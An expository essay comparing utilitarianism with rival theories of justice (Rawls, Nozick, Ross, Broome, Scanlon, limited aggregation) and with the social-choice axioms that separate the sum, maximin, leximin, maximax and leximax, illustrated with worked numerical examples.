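The usual definitions of teleological and deontological theories come from *Ethics*, by the American philosopher William Frankena (1963). A teleologist holds that whether an act is right depends, directly or indirectly, on how much nonmoral good it produces compared with the alternatives. Nonmoral goods, such as pleasure, knowledge or power, are things someone can call good without making a moral judgment. The good has to be nonmoral because a theory that explained moral goodness by the moral goodness of its results would be circular. A deontologist denies that the amount of good produced is the only thing that ultimately makes acts right, and holds that an act may be right because it keeps a promise or is just, even if another act would do more good. Deontologists can hold any view about what is good, including Bentham's view that it is pleasure.

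Following Frankena, Rawls calls a theory teleological if it first defines the good independently of the right and then defines the right as whatever maximizes the good. A theory is deontological if it does not do both. Deontological theories can still take consequences into account, though people sometimes suppose otherwise, and Rawls says that a theory which ignored them would be "irrational, crazy".

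Rawls's theory of justice is deontological because it does not define the right as maximizing the good. For the sake of comparison, he accepts the utilitarian view that the good is the satisfaction of rational desire. But the people in his original position choose equal liberty and limits on inequality without asking which institutions would produce the most satisfaction. Just institutions might still produce the most, but only by coincidence.

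Maximin as a formula and Rawls's theory of justice are different rivals to utilitarianism. Making the lowest level of well-being as high as possible is still a goal for everyone to pursue, and it only replaces the goal of maximizing the sum. Rawls, however, does not argue for raising the lowest share on the ground that a society with a higher minimum contains more good.

Rawls and the utilitarians also disagree about which satisfactions count. Suppose 90 people each gain 1 unit of well-being from seeing ten others barred from public office, and the ten lose 8 each. The gains total 90 and the losses 80, so the sum favors the ban. A utilitarian may still oppose the ban because of its other effects, but has to count the pleasure of the 90. In Rawls's theory their pleasure has no weight, because it depends on violating a principle of equal liberty that they would have accepted in the original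 position. Rawls calls this the priority of the right over the good. Harsanyi excludes malicious preferences from the sum, so he would reach the same verdict if the pleasure came from malice. But he then needs a reason for excluding them that does not already rely on a view about how people should treat each other.

### One distribution with two histories

A list of well-being levels, such as distribution A (10, 10, 10) or B (4, 20, 21), leaves out how people reached those levels. Suppose three farmers start at A with equal shares of good land. Person 1 trades his share to the other two for a fishing boat, knowing the risks, and the boat sinks. The other two prosper with the extra land, and the result is B.

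Suppose instead that persons 2 and 3 forge a deed and take person 1's land. He believes that a court has honestly ruled against him and never learns the truth. The three again end up at B, with person 1 just as badly off as he would have been after losing the boat and the others just as well off as they would have been after the trade.

Everyone's well-being is the same in both histories, so a welfarist has to rank the two outcomes as equally good. This applies to maximin and maximax as much as to the sum, because the lowest level is 4 and the highest is 21 whether the land changed hands by trade or by forgery. The utilitarian also has to accept that the forgery made things better, because it raised the total from 30 at A to 45 at B.

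### Entitlement

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* contains the best-known theory that judges a distribution by its history. The theory has three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how someone can come to own something unowned, roughly by taking it without making others worse off. The principle of transfer covers sales, gifts and other voluntary exchanges. The principle of rectification covers what to do about past violations. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have under these principles, whatever the distribution looks like. Nozick goes on to argue that only a minimal state can be just (Vallentyne 2011, *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*).

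Nozick's main argument starts with any distribution the reader considers just. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over the season a million people gladly pay it, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick concludes that if the fans were entitled to their money and each chose to give Chamberlain 25 cents of it, the new distribution is also just. People who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Any society that wants to preserve a favored pattern, such as equality, will have to continually stop people from making such exchanges or take back what they have exchanged.

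A utilitarian has no objection to the ticket sales, because the fans presumably enjoy the games more than anything else they could buy for 25 cents. A utilitarian would also favor taxing away $100,000 of Chamberlain's earnings if the money would do more for poor families than for him, even after allowing for any effect on his willingness to play. Nozick would reject the tax, because he considers taxing earnings to be on a par with forced labor.

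Critics reply that the argument is circular. In the starting distribution the reader favored, people may have held their money subject to taxation. If so, the fans were never entitled to give Chamberlain 25 cents free of tax, and taxing it takes nothing that was fully his. The philosopher G. A. Cohen added that the exchange can affect people who took no part in it, including children not yet born, who will grow up in a society where some families have much more power than others.

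The example is also a stronger objection to some principles than to others. Nozick distinguishes patterned principles, which match people's shares to some feature such as merit or need, from current time-slice principles, which depend only on how much people have at a given moment. A utilitarian who compares sums of utility holds a time-slice principle. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, agrees that time-slice principles have a major problem, but points out that not every patterned principle is a time-slice principle. A principle that rewards past effort, for example, also depends on history.

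In the case of the farmers, Nozick would call the distribution just if it came about by the trade and unjust if it came about by forgery. He would not say whether B after a trade is better than A, since both are just. His theory only sorts distributions into just and unjust, whereas the utilitarian sum also ranks the just ones. Even this division is often hard to apply to actual societies, because almost all land has at some time changed hands through conquest or fraud. Nozick accepts that where the history is unknown, raising the position of whichever group is worst off might roughly correct for past injustice. In practice, someone with his principles might have to support a good deal of redistribution.

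### Rights as vetoes

Nozick's theory depends on the idea that a right can forbid an act even if the act would do more good. In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, Nagel describes such a right as a limited veto. Person 1 can veto the forgery even though he would lose only 6 and the others would gain 21 between them. Rights may be absolute or may give way when enough harm is at stake, but below that point the total gain to others does not count against them.

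Nagel thinks only rights against being treated in certain ways can give each person a veto. If everyone could veto any act that left them to die, no act would be permissible in an emergency where someone is bound to die. A right not to be killed avoids this problem because other people can always respect it by not killing.

These rights also differ from a goal of preventing violations. Someone who only wanted as few murders as possible would commit one murder to prevent five. According to Nagel, a right not to be murdered forbids this, and so protects each person more strongly than a rule that merely counted murder as a great evil. He admits that this does little to explain why we should have such rights. It is strange to care so much about murder that one must not commit it even to prevent more murders, and Nagel says philosophers understand this part of ethics poorly. He also thinks a morality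 consisting only of rights leaves out too much, because it gives no weight to how well things turn out overall.

### Desert

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) observes that utilitarians who tell us to maximize pleasure rely on two claims, that whatever produces the most good is right and that only pleasure is good in itself. He says they argued carefully for the second but largely assumed the first. Ross rejects both. He imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Most people think so small a difference does not justify breaking the promise.

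The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the idea of a prima facie duty the most innovative part of Ross's theory. A prima facie duty is a consideration, such as having made a promise, that makes an act one's duty unless a weightier consideration opposes it. Ross included a duty of justice, which is to prevent or correct distributions of happiness that do not match what people deserve.

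Ross's argument for desert compares two imaginary worlds that contain the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous people are happy and the vicious people are miserable, while in the second it is the reverse. Ross thought that hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first world better. If each world contained one virtuous person and one vicious person, their respective levels of well-being might be 9 and 3 in the first world, and 3 and 9 in the second. Both worlds would then have the same total, minimum and maximum, so utilitarianism, maximin and maximax would rank them equally.

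Shelly Kagan developed this idea in *The Geometry of Desert* (2012). Roughly, each person deserves a certain level of well-being, and an outcome is better from the standpoint of desert the closer people are to the levels they deserve. Suppose Ann deserves 10 and has 8, while Bob deserves 4 and has 6. A change that gave Ann 1 more unit and took 2 from Bob would bring them both closer to what they deserve. A utilitarian would reject it because the total falls from 14 to 13. The case is harder if Bob loses 2 and nobody gains. The change is still better from the standpoint of desert, but many people who like Ross's comparison do not want to make anyone worse off for no one's benefit. They can say that Bob's well-being matters as well as desert.

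It is also unclear how people come to deserve anything. Rawls argues that nobody deserves their native talents or the family they grew up in, so they do not deserve the extra income these bring. Nagel points out that undeserved inequalities need a special justification only if there is already some reason to prefer equality. Without one, they might be neither just nor unjust. A utilitarian can also justify any inequality that increases total utility. Nozick answers that people can be entitled to things they do not deserve, as Chamberlain may be entitled to his earnings whether or not he deserves to be tall. Rawls's argument is therefore more damaging to a principle that rewards talent than to one that protects ownership, and it doesn't directly apply to Ross's example, which is about virtue.

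### Fairness and the strength of claims

Broome, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism, thinks fairness is a separate value. He distinguishes claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A patient's pain gives her a claim to the hospital's medicine, which means the hospital owes it to her in particular. If curing her would also please her employer, that is a reason to treat her but not part of her claim. Fairness requires people to receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claims. If three patients have claims in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 and there are 12 doses, they should get 6, 4 and 2. A utilitarian would give each dose to whoever would benefit most from it, which could mean giving all 12 to one patient.

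Satisfying claims in proportion to their strength gives weaker claims some weight. If the hospital always gave everything to the person with the strongest claim, it would treat people with slightly weaker claims as if they had none. When a good cannot be divided, Broome recommends a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If one of two candidates has a claim twice as strong as the other's, that candidate gets a two-thirds chance. Broome's theory extends Diamond's defense of the coin toss from equal claims to unequal ones. Critics object that the right chances are almost impossible to work out in practice, since nobody knows how to measure whether one claim is exactly twice as strong as another.

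Broome's principle concerns only how people fare compared with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that candidates with equal claims have been treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same, even if they get "none at all". If the three farmers have equal claims to well-being, (0, 0, 0) is therefore as fair as (10, 10, 10) and fairer than (4, 20, 21). Nobody could judge distributions by fairness alone, and Broome does not.

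Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a case where someone can save either one person or five others. In his view, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, because it gives everyone an equal chance. But he thinks one should save the five without tossing, since the greater good outweighs the unfairness to the one.

Broome and Ross both have to weigh considerations without a formula. Rawls uses "intuitionism" for theories with several basic principles and no rule for ranking them. He imagines two people who both value a large total of satisfaction and an equal distribution of it. One gives more weight to equality and considers two arrangements equally just, while the other cares more about the total and prefers one of them. They can't settle who is right from the principles they share. A utilitarian can fairly claim an advantage, because once people's levels of well-being are known,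 adding them up gives one answer. Ross could reply that a definite answer is no use if it is wrong, and people who share the principles at least know what to argue about.

### Complaints from one person at a time

Nagel and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon try to take everyone's interests into account without adding them up. Nagel compares utilitarianism to a vote in which each interest counts according to its size, so that enough small interests can outvote a large one. He proposes comparing individuals in pairs instead. For each option, one finds the person with the strongest complaint against it. The best option is the one for which this strongest complaint is weakest.

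Nagel illustrates this with a father of two children. One child is healthy and happy, and the other has a painful disability. If the family moves to a city, the second child can get special treatment, but the neighborhood will be unpleasant and dangerous for the first. If they move to a suburb, the first child will flourish. We can suppose that the suburb would give the first child 10 more units of well-being than the city, and that the city would give the second child 6 more than the suburb. A utilitarian would choose the suburb. Nagel thinks helping the second child is more urgent because that child is worse off, although other considerations might outweigh this. If there were another healthy child who would also gain 10 units from the suburb, the suburb's advantage in total well-being would rise from 4 units to 14, but Nagel thinks helping the disabled child would be just as urgent.

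Scanlon turned the idea of individual complaints into a general account of right and wrong in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. On his view, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. He asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could accept, because an unusually self-sacrificing person might reasonably accept a terrible burden for the good of others, even though someone else could reasonably refuse it.

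Unlike Rawls's choosers, the people in Scanlon's account know who they are, and they want to find rules that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Scanlon criticizes both Harsanyi and Rawls for asking instead what a single self-interested person would choose without knowing his position. An arrangement with the highest average utility might leave a few people extremely badly off. Even if it were a good gamble for someone with an equal chance of being anyone, those few could reasonably object that nobody would be nearly so badly off under a more equal arrangement.

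Whether a person can reasonably object to a rule depends on the alternatives. In the farmers' case, person 1 has a strong complaint against a rule that lets people forge deeds. His complaint against a rule that lets people make risky trades is much weaker, because he could have kept his land and because everyone would lose a lot if the law forbade such trades. Scanlon's theory can therefore distinguish the two histories without starting from property rights.

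The theory is less definite when the choice is only between A and B. Person 1 would lose 6 in moving from A to B, while persons 2 and 3 would lose 10 and 11 by staying at A. If the strength of a complaint is the size of the loss, person 3 has the strongest complaint, against A, and B is the better choice. If the complaint of anyone who is worse off always comes first, A is better, as it is under maximin. Scanlon considers both how badly off someone would be and how much they stand to gain or lose, but does not say how to combine these. Nor does he measure complaints by the strength of people's desires. In an earlier article, which Nagel quotes, he observed that a man's willingness to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god does not make his claim to help with the monument as strong as his claim to help with getting food.

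### When numbers should count

Comparing complaints one at a time is most attractive when the alternative is to let many tiny benefits outweigh a disaster for one person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. If Jones would lose 50 units of well-being and each of ten million viewers would lose 0.01, the viewers' losses add up to 100,000, so utilitarianism seems to require leaving Jones there until the match is over. Comparing complaints one at a time favours rescuing him, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

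But the same method gives strange results when the complaints are equally strong, as when we can save either one person or five others from death. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek accepted the conclusion that we may save either the one or the five. Most people disagree. Scanlon later argued that the numbers can break the tie. If there were one person on each side, their claims would balance. If adding a second person to one side made no difference, we would be treating her life as if it did not matter, and she could reasonably complain.

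This argument doesn't help if the claims are slightly unequal. Many people think we should save a thousand people from losing both legs rather than save one person from dying, although the one would lose more than any of the thousand. Nagel similarly could not believe that preventing severe hardship for a few very poor people always comes before preventing slightly less severe hardship for any number of other struggling people. He thought some differences in urgency might be so great that numbers never matter, but concluded that comparing individual complaints could not fully explain when numbers matter.

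Philosophers now call the view he was reaching for limited aggregation. Alex Voorhoeve set out an influential version in 2014, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* He allows claims to be added together, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant when compared with the strongest claim it competes with. We can make this definite by supposing that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong. Consider three groups, of which we can save only one:

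| Group | Loss for each person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 100 | 100 |
| 3 people | 40 | 120 |
| 12 people | 12 | 144 |

We should save the three rather than the one, because claims of 40 are relevant to a claim of 100. We should save the twelve rather than the three, because claims of 12 are relevant to claims of 40. But we should save the one rather than the twelve, because 12 is less than a quarter of 100, so the twelve claims are not relevant. These comparisons form a cycle, so they do not rank the three groups, whereas a utilitarian ranks them by their total losses. Voorhoeve accepts that what we should choose can depend on which other options we have, and he thinks this is reasonable for a view about competing claims.

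Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) raised further problems about adding people to the competing groups. If we add one person who will lose 100 to each group in the choice between the three and the twelve, the two equal claims seem like they should balance. But they raise the strongest claim on each side to 100. The claims of 12 are then no longer relevant, while the claims of 40 still are, so we should save the group with the three instead of the group with the twelve. Cancelling equal claims on opposite sides before applying the threshold would fix this kind of case, but it would not break the circle.

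Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) adds an argument from risk. Suppose a million people are about to have a migraine, and a pill would prevent it but has a one in a million chance of killing whoever takes it. People often accept greater risks for smaller benefits, so each of them may have good reason to want the pill. If everyone takes it, we should expect about one death. Someone who would never let one person die to spare a million others a migraine therefore has to either forbid a pill that is in each person's interest or explain why the risk makes such a difference. The same conflict between people's prospects and the eventual results divides egalitarians from Harsanyi.

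These arguments don't make it easier to accept leaving Jones in the transmitter room, but they do mean that people who refuse to add up harms without limit have to give up something else that seems obvious, such as the idea that outcomes can be ranked consistently. Utilitarians can reasonably ask whether we should trust their arithmetic less than our feelings about very large numbers of very small harms, or the reverse.

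### Rights as useful rules

The simplest utilitarian reply to the case of the forged deed is that theft nearly always has other effects. People who fear it spend money on locks and lawyers, and they are less willing to improve land that someone may take from them. Persons 2 and 3 may also forge more deeds after succeeding once. B's total is 15 higher than A's, so if these effects lower the three farmers' total by more than 15 units, the forgery has made things worse. This gives a utilitarian good reason to condemn ordinary theft, but it doesn't answer the original case, where (4, 20, 21) already includes all the effects.

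A more general reply is that rights are rules which do the most good when people treat them as nearly unbreakable. In Rawls's fair account of this reply, experience has taught people that society does best by respecting liberty, property and desert except in extraordinary circumstances. Even an excessive attachment to rights can be useful, because it counteracts people's tendency to violate them for their own benefit. Our horror at the forgery is then a valuable habit, but we should not expect it to fit an artificial case in which the theft does no further harm. Rawls says that utilitarians treat our convictions about justice as "a socially useful illusion".

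In their introduction to *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, Miller and Williams (1982) trace this line of thought to Hume, who regarded ordinary morality as accumulated wisdom about what makes people happy. They also describe David Lyons's interpretation of Mill, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a rule worth enforcing by law, public disapproval or the agent's own conscience, after allowing for the harm that enforcement does. An act is not wrong merely because another would produce more happiness. Obligations of justice are those that correspond to someone else's rights. On this reading, a utilitarian can say that persons 2 and 3 violated person 1's rights and acted wrongly, even though the total went up.

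The usefulness of moral rules doesn't show that people accept them because they are useful. In the introduction's example, salt may be good for us, but that doesn't explain why we like it. A utilitarian can give up the claim about people's motives and still say that usefulness justifies the rules. The deontologist will object that this is the wrong justification. Person 1's complaint is that the others took his land, and he would have the same complaint if a rule allowing forgery did slightly more good than a rule against it. Even if Mill's rules make the forgery wrong, a utilitarian who judges outcomes by the sum must still say that B is equally good whether it came about by forgery or by trade.

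### Desert as part of the good

Some consequentialists prefer to change how they value outcomes. In a 1995 article, *Adjusting Utility for Justice*, Fred Feldman proposed that the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether the person who receives it deserves it. If we multiply a virtuous person's well-being by 1.5 and a vicious person's by 0.5, Ross's world in which the virtuous person has 9 and the vicious person has 3 is worth 15. The world with these levels reversed is worth 9.

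The same method can distinguish the two histories of B. If gains from theft have no value, persons 2 and 3 count as having only the 10 units they each had at A. The outcome of the forgery is then worth 4 + 10 + 10 = 24, which is less than A's 30, while the outcome of the trade is still worth 45. The consequentialist can agree with most people about both cases and still recommend whatever produces the most value. But the two histories contain the same levels of well-being, so anyone who gives them different values has abandoned welfarism.

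Rawls argues that such a theory is not teleological in the classical sense either. A classical utilitarian can first measure pleasure or satisfaction without any standard of right, and then say that right action produces the most of it. This is no longer possible once the distribution of goods itself counts as a good, because how to distribute things is already a question about what is right. To discount the gains from the forgery, we have to know that the land belonged to person 1 and that forging a deed is a wrongful way to get it. If desert depends on virtue, the theory also risks the circle that Frankena described, in which we need to know which acts are right to decide who is virtuous, and who is virtuous to decide which acts are right.

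This is an objection to calling the theory utilitarian, but the theory might still be true. Ross counted the matching of happiness to virtue among the things that make the world good. In a later book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described justice as a "situational good", which lies in the relations between individuals and not in any one person's activities or enjoyments. He remained a deontologist because he still denied that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. A consequentialist can reject that denial and accept his view of justice, but she can then no longer settle a dispute over property by adding up well-being, because she has to know who owns what before she can start adding.

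## The axioms that separate the sum, the minimum and the maximum

Welfarists can judge a distribution without knowing who owns what, but they still need a rule for combining everyone's well-being. In the 1970s several economists began to compare such rules by breaking them down into axioms, simple conditions that a rule may or may not satisfy. The sum, maximin and maximax satisfy several of the same axioms, as do leximin and leximax, the tie-breaking versions of maximin and maximax.

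The framework comes from a 1970 book by Sen. He imagined an observer who knows how well off each person would be under each option and wants a rule that ranks the options whatever those levels of well-being are. The rule must compare every pair of options, and its rankings must be transitive. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) adds two conditions. Independence requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people fare under those two. Strong Pareto requires two options to be equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and one to be better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Together, these conditions mean that the observer can rank options only by the lists of people's levels of well-being.

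Anyone who thinks the three farmers' outcome is worse after the forgery than after the trade has to reject strong Pareto, even if it looks attractive in other cases.

### Five axioms

Under anonymity, exchanging people's levels of well-being makes a distribution neither better nor worse. Ann at 4 and Bob at 20 is as good as Ann at 20 and Bob at 4. This is the principle of impartiality that fixed the weights in Harsanyi's theorem. All five rules satisfy it, but a rule that counted Ann's well-being twice would not. Ross would reject the axiom if Ann were virtuous and Bob vicious.

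The sum, leximin and leximax satisfy strong Pareto. Maximin and maximax violate it because they can rank two distributions equally even when one person gains and nobody loses. For example, if Ann rises from 4 to 10 while Bob stays at 20, maximax ranks the two distributions equally. Both rules satisfy a weaker version of the axiom, under which a change is an improvement if everybody gains.

Continuity requires that if one distribution remains at least as good as another while its levels approach a limit, it is still at least as good at the limit. Leximin violates this. It ranks Ann at 4.1 and Bob at 5 above Ann at 4 and Bob at 20, and it would do so if Ann's 4.1 were any other number above 4. When her level reaches exactly 4, Bob's level breaks the tie and the ranking reverses. Leximax violates continuity in a similar way at the top of the distribution, while the sum, maximin and maximax satisfy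 it.

Continuity matters partly because nobody can measure well-being exactly. A tiny error in measuring Ann's well-being could lead a follower of leximin to impose a loss of 15 on Bob for no reason. A defender of leximin can answer that this is a problem with our measurements, and that if Ann really is better off at 4.001, her claim still comes first.

Separability, the main premise of Fleming's theorem, requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the levels of people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose that Ann is at 4 and Bob is at 10, that a policy would move them to 6 and 7, and that Cat's level is the same either way. If Cat is at 8, maximin ranks the policy above the status quo, because the lowest level rises from 4 to 6. If Cat is at 2, maximin ranks the two equally. Maximax ranks the policy below the status quo if Cat is at 8, but ranks the two equally if she is at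 12. The rankings given by the other three rules do not depend on Cat's level. The sum and leximax rank the policy below the status quo, and leximin ranks it above.

In a later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out a practical advantage of separability. A government that accepts it does not have to decide exactly who belongs to society, as long as it includes everyone the decision affects.

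The fifth axiom is Peter Hammond's equity condition. It applies when a change affects only two people and the same person is worse off before and after it. If the change benefits the worse-off person and harms the better-off one, the axiom requires that it not make things worse overall. Suppose Ann rises from 4 to 5 and Bob falls from 20 to 10. The axiom applies because Bob remains better off. The change makes things better under maximin and leximin. It makes things worse under the sum, because the total falls from 24 to 15, and under maximax and leximax, because the highest level falls.

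Hammond's condition is much stronger than the transfer principle named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, which covers only cases where Ann gains exactly as much as Bob loses. Hammond's condition puts no limit on how much Bob may lose for each unit that Ann gains, as long as he does not fall below her. The sum satisfies a weak form of the transfer principle, because equal transfers leave it unchanged.

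| Axiom | Sum | Maximin | Leximin | Maximax | Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong Pareto | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Separability | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Hammond's equity condition | no | yes | yes | no | no |

A strict form of Hammond's condition requires the change to be an improvement. Leximin also satisfies this form, but maximin doesn't, because it is indifferent between the two options for Ann and Bob if Cat is at 2.

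Of the five rules, only the sum satisfies the first four axioms, but some rules outside the five satisfy them too. Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple prioritarian rule adds up the square roots of people's levels. It favors raising Ann from 4 to 5 if Bob falls from 20 to 19, because the square root of her level rises by 0.24 and that of his level falls by 0.11. It opposes the change if Bob instead falls to 10. This rule is anonymous, continuous and separable, and it satisfies strong Pareto. Deriving the sum from these four axioms therefore requires a further assumption about what the numbers mean.

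### Comparing levels and comparing gains

"Ann is worse off than Bob" compares two people's levels of well-being, while "Ann would gain more than Bob would lose" compares changes in well-being. Someone may be able to make one kind of comparison without the other. Suppose Ann and Bob are hiking with altimeters that measure climbs correctly, but they set them to zero at different heights. The altimeters show who has climbed further today but not who is higher. A person watching from across the valley may see that Bob is higher but not by how much.

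If only gains are comparable, the zero on each person's scale is arbitrary, so we can add a different constant to each person's numbers without changing the information. If only levels are comparable, we can replace all the numbers with others in the same order, as long as we use the same replacement for everybody. The table shows what these changes do to two distributions, E and F, with Ann's level first and Bob's second.

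| Numbers used | E | F | Larger sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16, 16 | 1, 36 | F (37 to 32) | E (16 to 1) |
| 30 added to Ann's scale | 46, 16 | 31, 36 | F (67 to 62) | F (31 to 16) |
| Square root of every number | 4, 4 | 1, 6 | E (8 to 7) | E (4 to 1) |

If we add 30 to Ann's numbers, she still loses 15 in moving from E to F and Bob still gains 20, so F still has the larger sum. But Ann is now above Bob in E, and maximin switches from E to F. If we instead take square roots of the original numbers, everyone stays in the same order, so maximin still favors E. The sum now favors E too, because square roots shrink large numbers more than small ones, which makes Ann's loss of 3 greater than Bob's gain of 2.

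*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) defines a comparison as meaningful if it is true under all the sets of numbers that carry the same information or false under all of them. A rule should use only meaningful comparisons, since otherwise its verdict would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The sum therefore requires comparable gains, and maximin, leximin, maximax and leximax require comparable levels.

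If no comparisons between people are meaningful, hardly any rules are left. We could then multiply Ann's numbers by any positive amount and leave Bob's alone. Doubling hers makes E's sum larger than F's, and multiplying them by 40 gives F the higher minimum. Under Arrow's impossibility theorem, as d'Aspremont and Gevers state it, the only rules that satisfy independence and strong Pareto in this situation are dictatorial, which means that one option ranks above another whenever one particular person is better off under it. This remains true even if we can measure each person's gains precisely on a private scale.

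### When only gains are comparable

In their main result about the sum, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show that it is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, and the assumption that gains are comparable between people but levels are not. They don't need to assume separability because it follows from the ban on comparing levels.

They adapted the proof from one that the mathematician John Milnor had used for decisions under uncertainty, and with two people it takes only a few lines. The distributions (10, 10) and (4, 16) have the same total. Because each person's zero is arbitrary, we may subtract 4 from Ann's number and 10 from Bob's in both. This leaves (6, 0) and (0, 6), which differ only in who has the 6. By anonymity they are equally good, so (10, 10) and (4, 16) are too. Strong Pareto then settles cases where the totals differ. Since (4, 17) is better than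 (4, 16), it is also better than (10, 10). With more people, we repeat the same steps until the two lists match.

An egalitarian will object to the subtraction. In the original numbers, one distribution is equal and the other puts Ann far below Bob. After the subtraction, each distribution has one person at 6 and one at 0, and nobody could tell which had been equal. The step is harmless if we have no idea who is worse off, or if it doesn't matter who is. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that utilitarianism's lack of concern for how levels are distributed is "built in the invariance axiom", by which they mean the assumption about arbitrary zeros.

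### When only levels are comparable

If we replace comparable gains with comparable levels, keep the other conditions and require separability, only leximin and leximax remain. A change that helps Ann and hurts Bob, who is better off than her either way, illustrates why. In one case, Ann would rise from 4 to 5 and Bob would fall from 20 to 10. In another, Ann would rise from 4 to 9 and Bob would fall from 10.1 to 10. The four levels come in the same order in both cases (Ann without the change, Ann with it, Bob with it, Bob without it). If only this order is meaningful, both cases must have the same answer, even though most people would find it much easier to side with Ann in the second.

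So either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. They cannot always tie. If Ann's rise to 5 left things as good as before, so would a rise to 4.5, since the order of the levels would be the same. Two distributions that both have Bob at 10, one with Ann at 5 and the other with Ann at 4.5, would then be equally good, which violates strong Pareto.

Separability also excludes other rules, such as one that compares the middle person first and uses the other people only to break ties. Suppose Ann rises from 4 to 5 and Bob falls from 20 to 10. Under this rule, the change is an improvement if Cat stays at 2, because the middle level rises from 4 to 5, but it makes things worse if Cat stays at 30, because the middle level falls from 20 to 10.

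To choose between leximin and leximax, d'Aspremont and Gevers add a minimal equity axiom. In their 1977 article, the axiom says only that the rule is not leximax. Their survey replaces it with a more informative condition: in at least one conflict between a worse-off and a better-off person, the option that favors the worse-off person is at least as good. A utilitarian could accept this condition, but when only levels are comparable, anyone who sides with the worse-off person in one case has to do so in every case.

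Only the equity axiom distinguishes leximin from leximax. The numbers could also measure primary goods instead of well-being, or excellence as Hurka's Nietzsche understands it, and a perfectionist could then accept the other axioms and reverse only the one about equity.

### From two people to everyone

Leximin can also be derived without any assumption about which comparisons are meaningful. This derivation goes back to Hammond's 1976 article *Equity, Arrow's Conditions and Rawls' Difference Principle*, which built on work by Steven Strasnick. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, leximin is the only transitive and complete ranking of lists of well-being levels that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond's equity condition.

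A condition about two people can have extreme consequences for a large society. Suppose that Ann is at 4 and that Bob and Cat are both at 20. By the strict form of the condition, it is better to raise Ann to 4.1 and lower Bob to 10, and better still to then raise Ann to 4.2 and lower Cat to 10. By transitivity, the final distribution, (4.2, 10, 10), is better than the original, (4, 20, 20). With a million other people, a million such steps, each with a smaller gain for Ann, would lead to the conclusion that a trivial gain for her outweighs a large loss for each of them. Arrow thought this implication of maximin hard to accept. Hammond later proved in *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) that several standards of equity extend in this way from conflicts between two people to social choice in general.

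Likewise, someone who adds up gains and losses in every conflict between two people, and accepts transitivity, has to add them up in all conflicts. In Scanlon's example of the accident at the television station, we can divide Jones's loss of 50 into ten million parts of 0.000005 and match each part with one viewer's loss of 0.01. In each pair, the viewer gains 2,000 times as much as Jones loses, so each exchange looks excellent, but making all of them means leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

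Both chains lead from a judgment about two people that many would accept to a conclusion that many would reject. Voorhoeve avoids the second chain's conclusion by giving up the consistent ranking that the chain requires. Anyone who wants to keep a consistent ranking has to reject one of the steps instead.

### When both are comparable

We can plausibly compare both levels and gains of well-being, at least roughly. The zero and the unit are then arbitrary but the same for everybody, so we may add one constant to all the numbers or multiply them all by one positive number. This gives us more information to use in a rule, which might seem to allow a range of compromises between the sum and leximin.

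Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, with at least three people, a rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability and respects these comparisons must be leximin, leximax, or a rule that ranks the larger of two unequal sums higher. The theorem does not determine how to rank two lists with equal sums, so a utilitarian can follow Sidgwick and prefer the more equal one. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers report a version that replaces anonymity with a weaker condition, so that some people can count for more than others in the sum.

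The rule that adds square roots is an obvious compromise, and its failure shows how the theorem works. The rule fails because its rankings depend on where zero is. It ranks (4, 4) above (0, 9), since 2 + 2 is more than 0 + 3. If we add 100 to every number, it ranks (100, 109) above (104, 104), by 20.44 to 20.40. If the zero is arbitrary, adding 100 doesn't change the situation the numbers describe, so the rule contradicts itself.

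Another compromise multiplies the lowest level by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1, and adds the results. Its rankings don't depend on where zero is set, but it violates separability. Suppose Ann would rise from 8 to 12 and Bob would fall from 20 to 13. If Cat stays at 4, Ann's gain counts double and Bob's loss counts once, so the score rises from 48 to 49. If Cat stays at 24, Ann's gain counts three times and Bob's loss counts double, so the score falls from 88 to 86. Among the distributions A (10, 10, 10), B (4, 20, 21) and C (1, 3, 38), the rule ranks B first with 73, A second with 60 and C last with 47. None of the five main rules produces this order.

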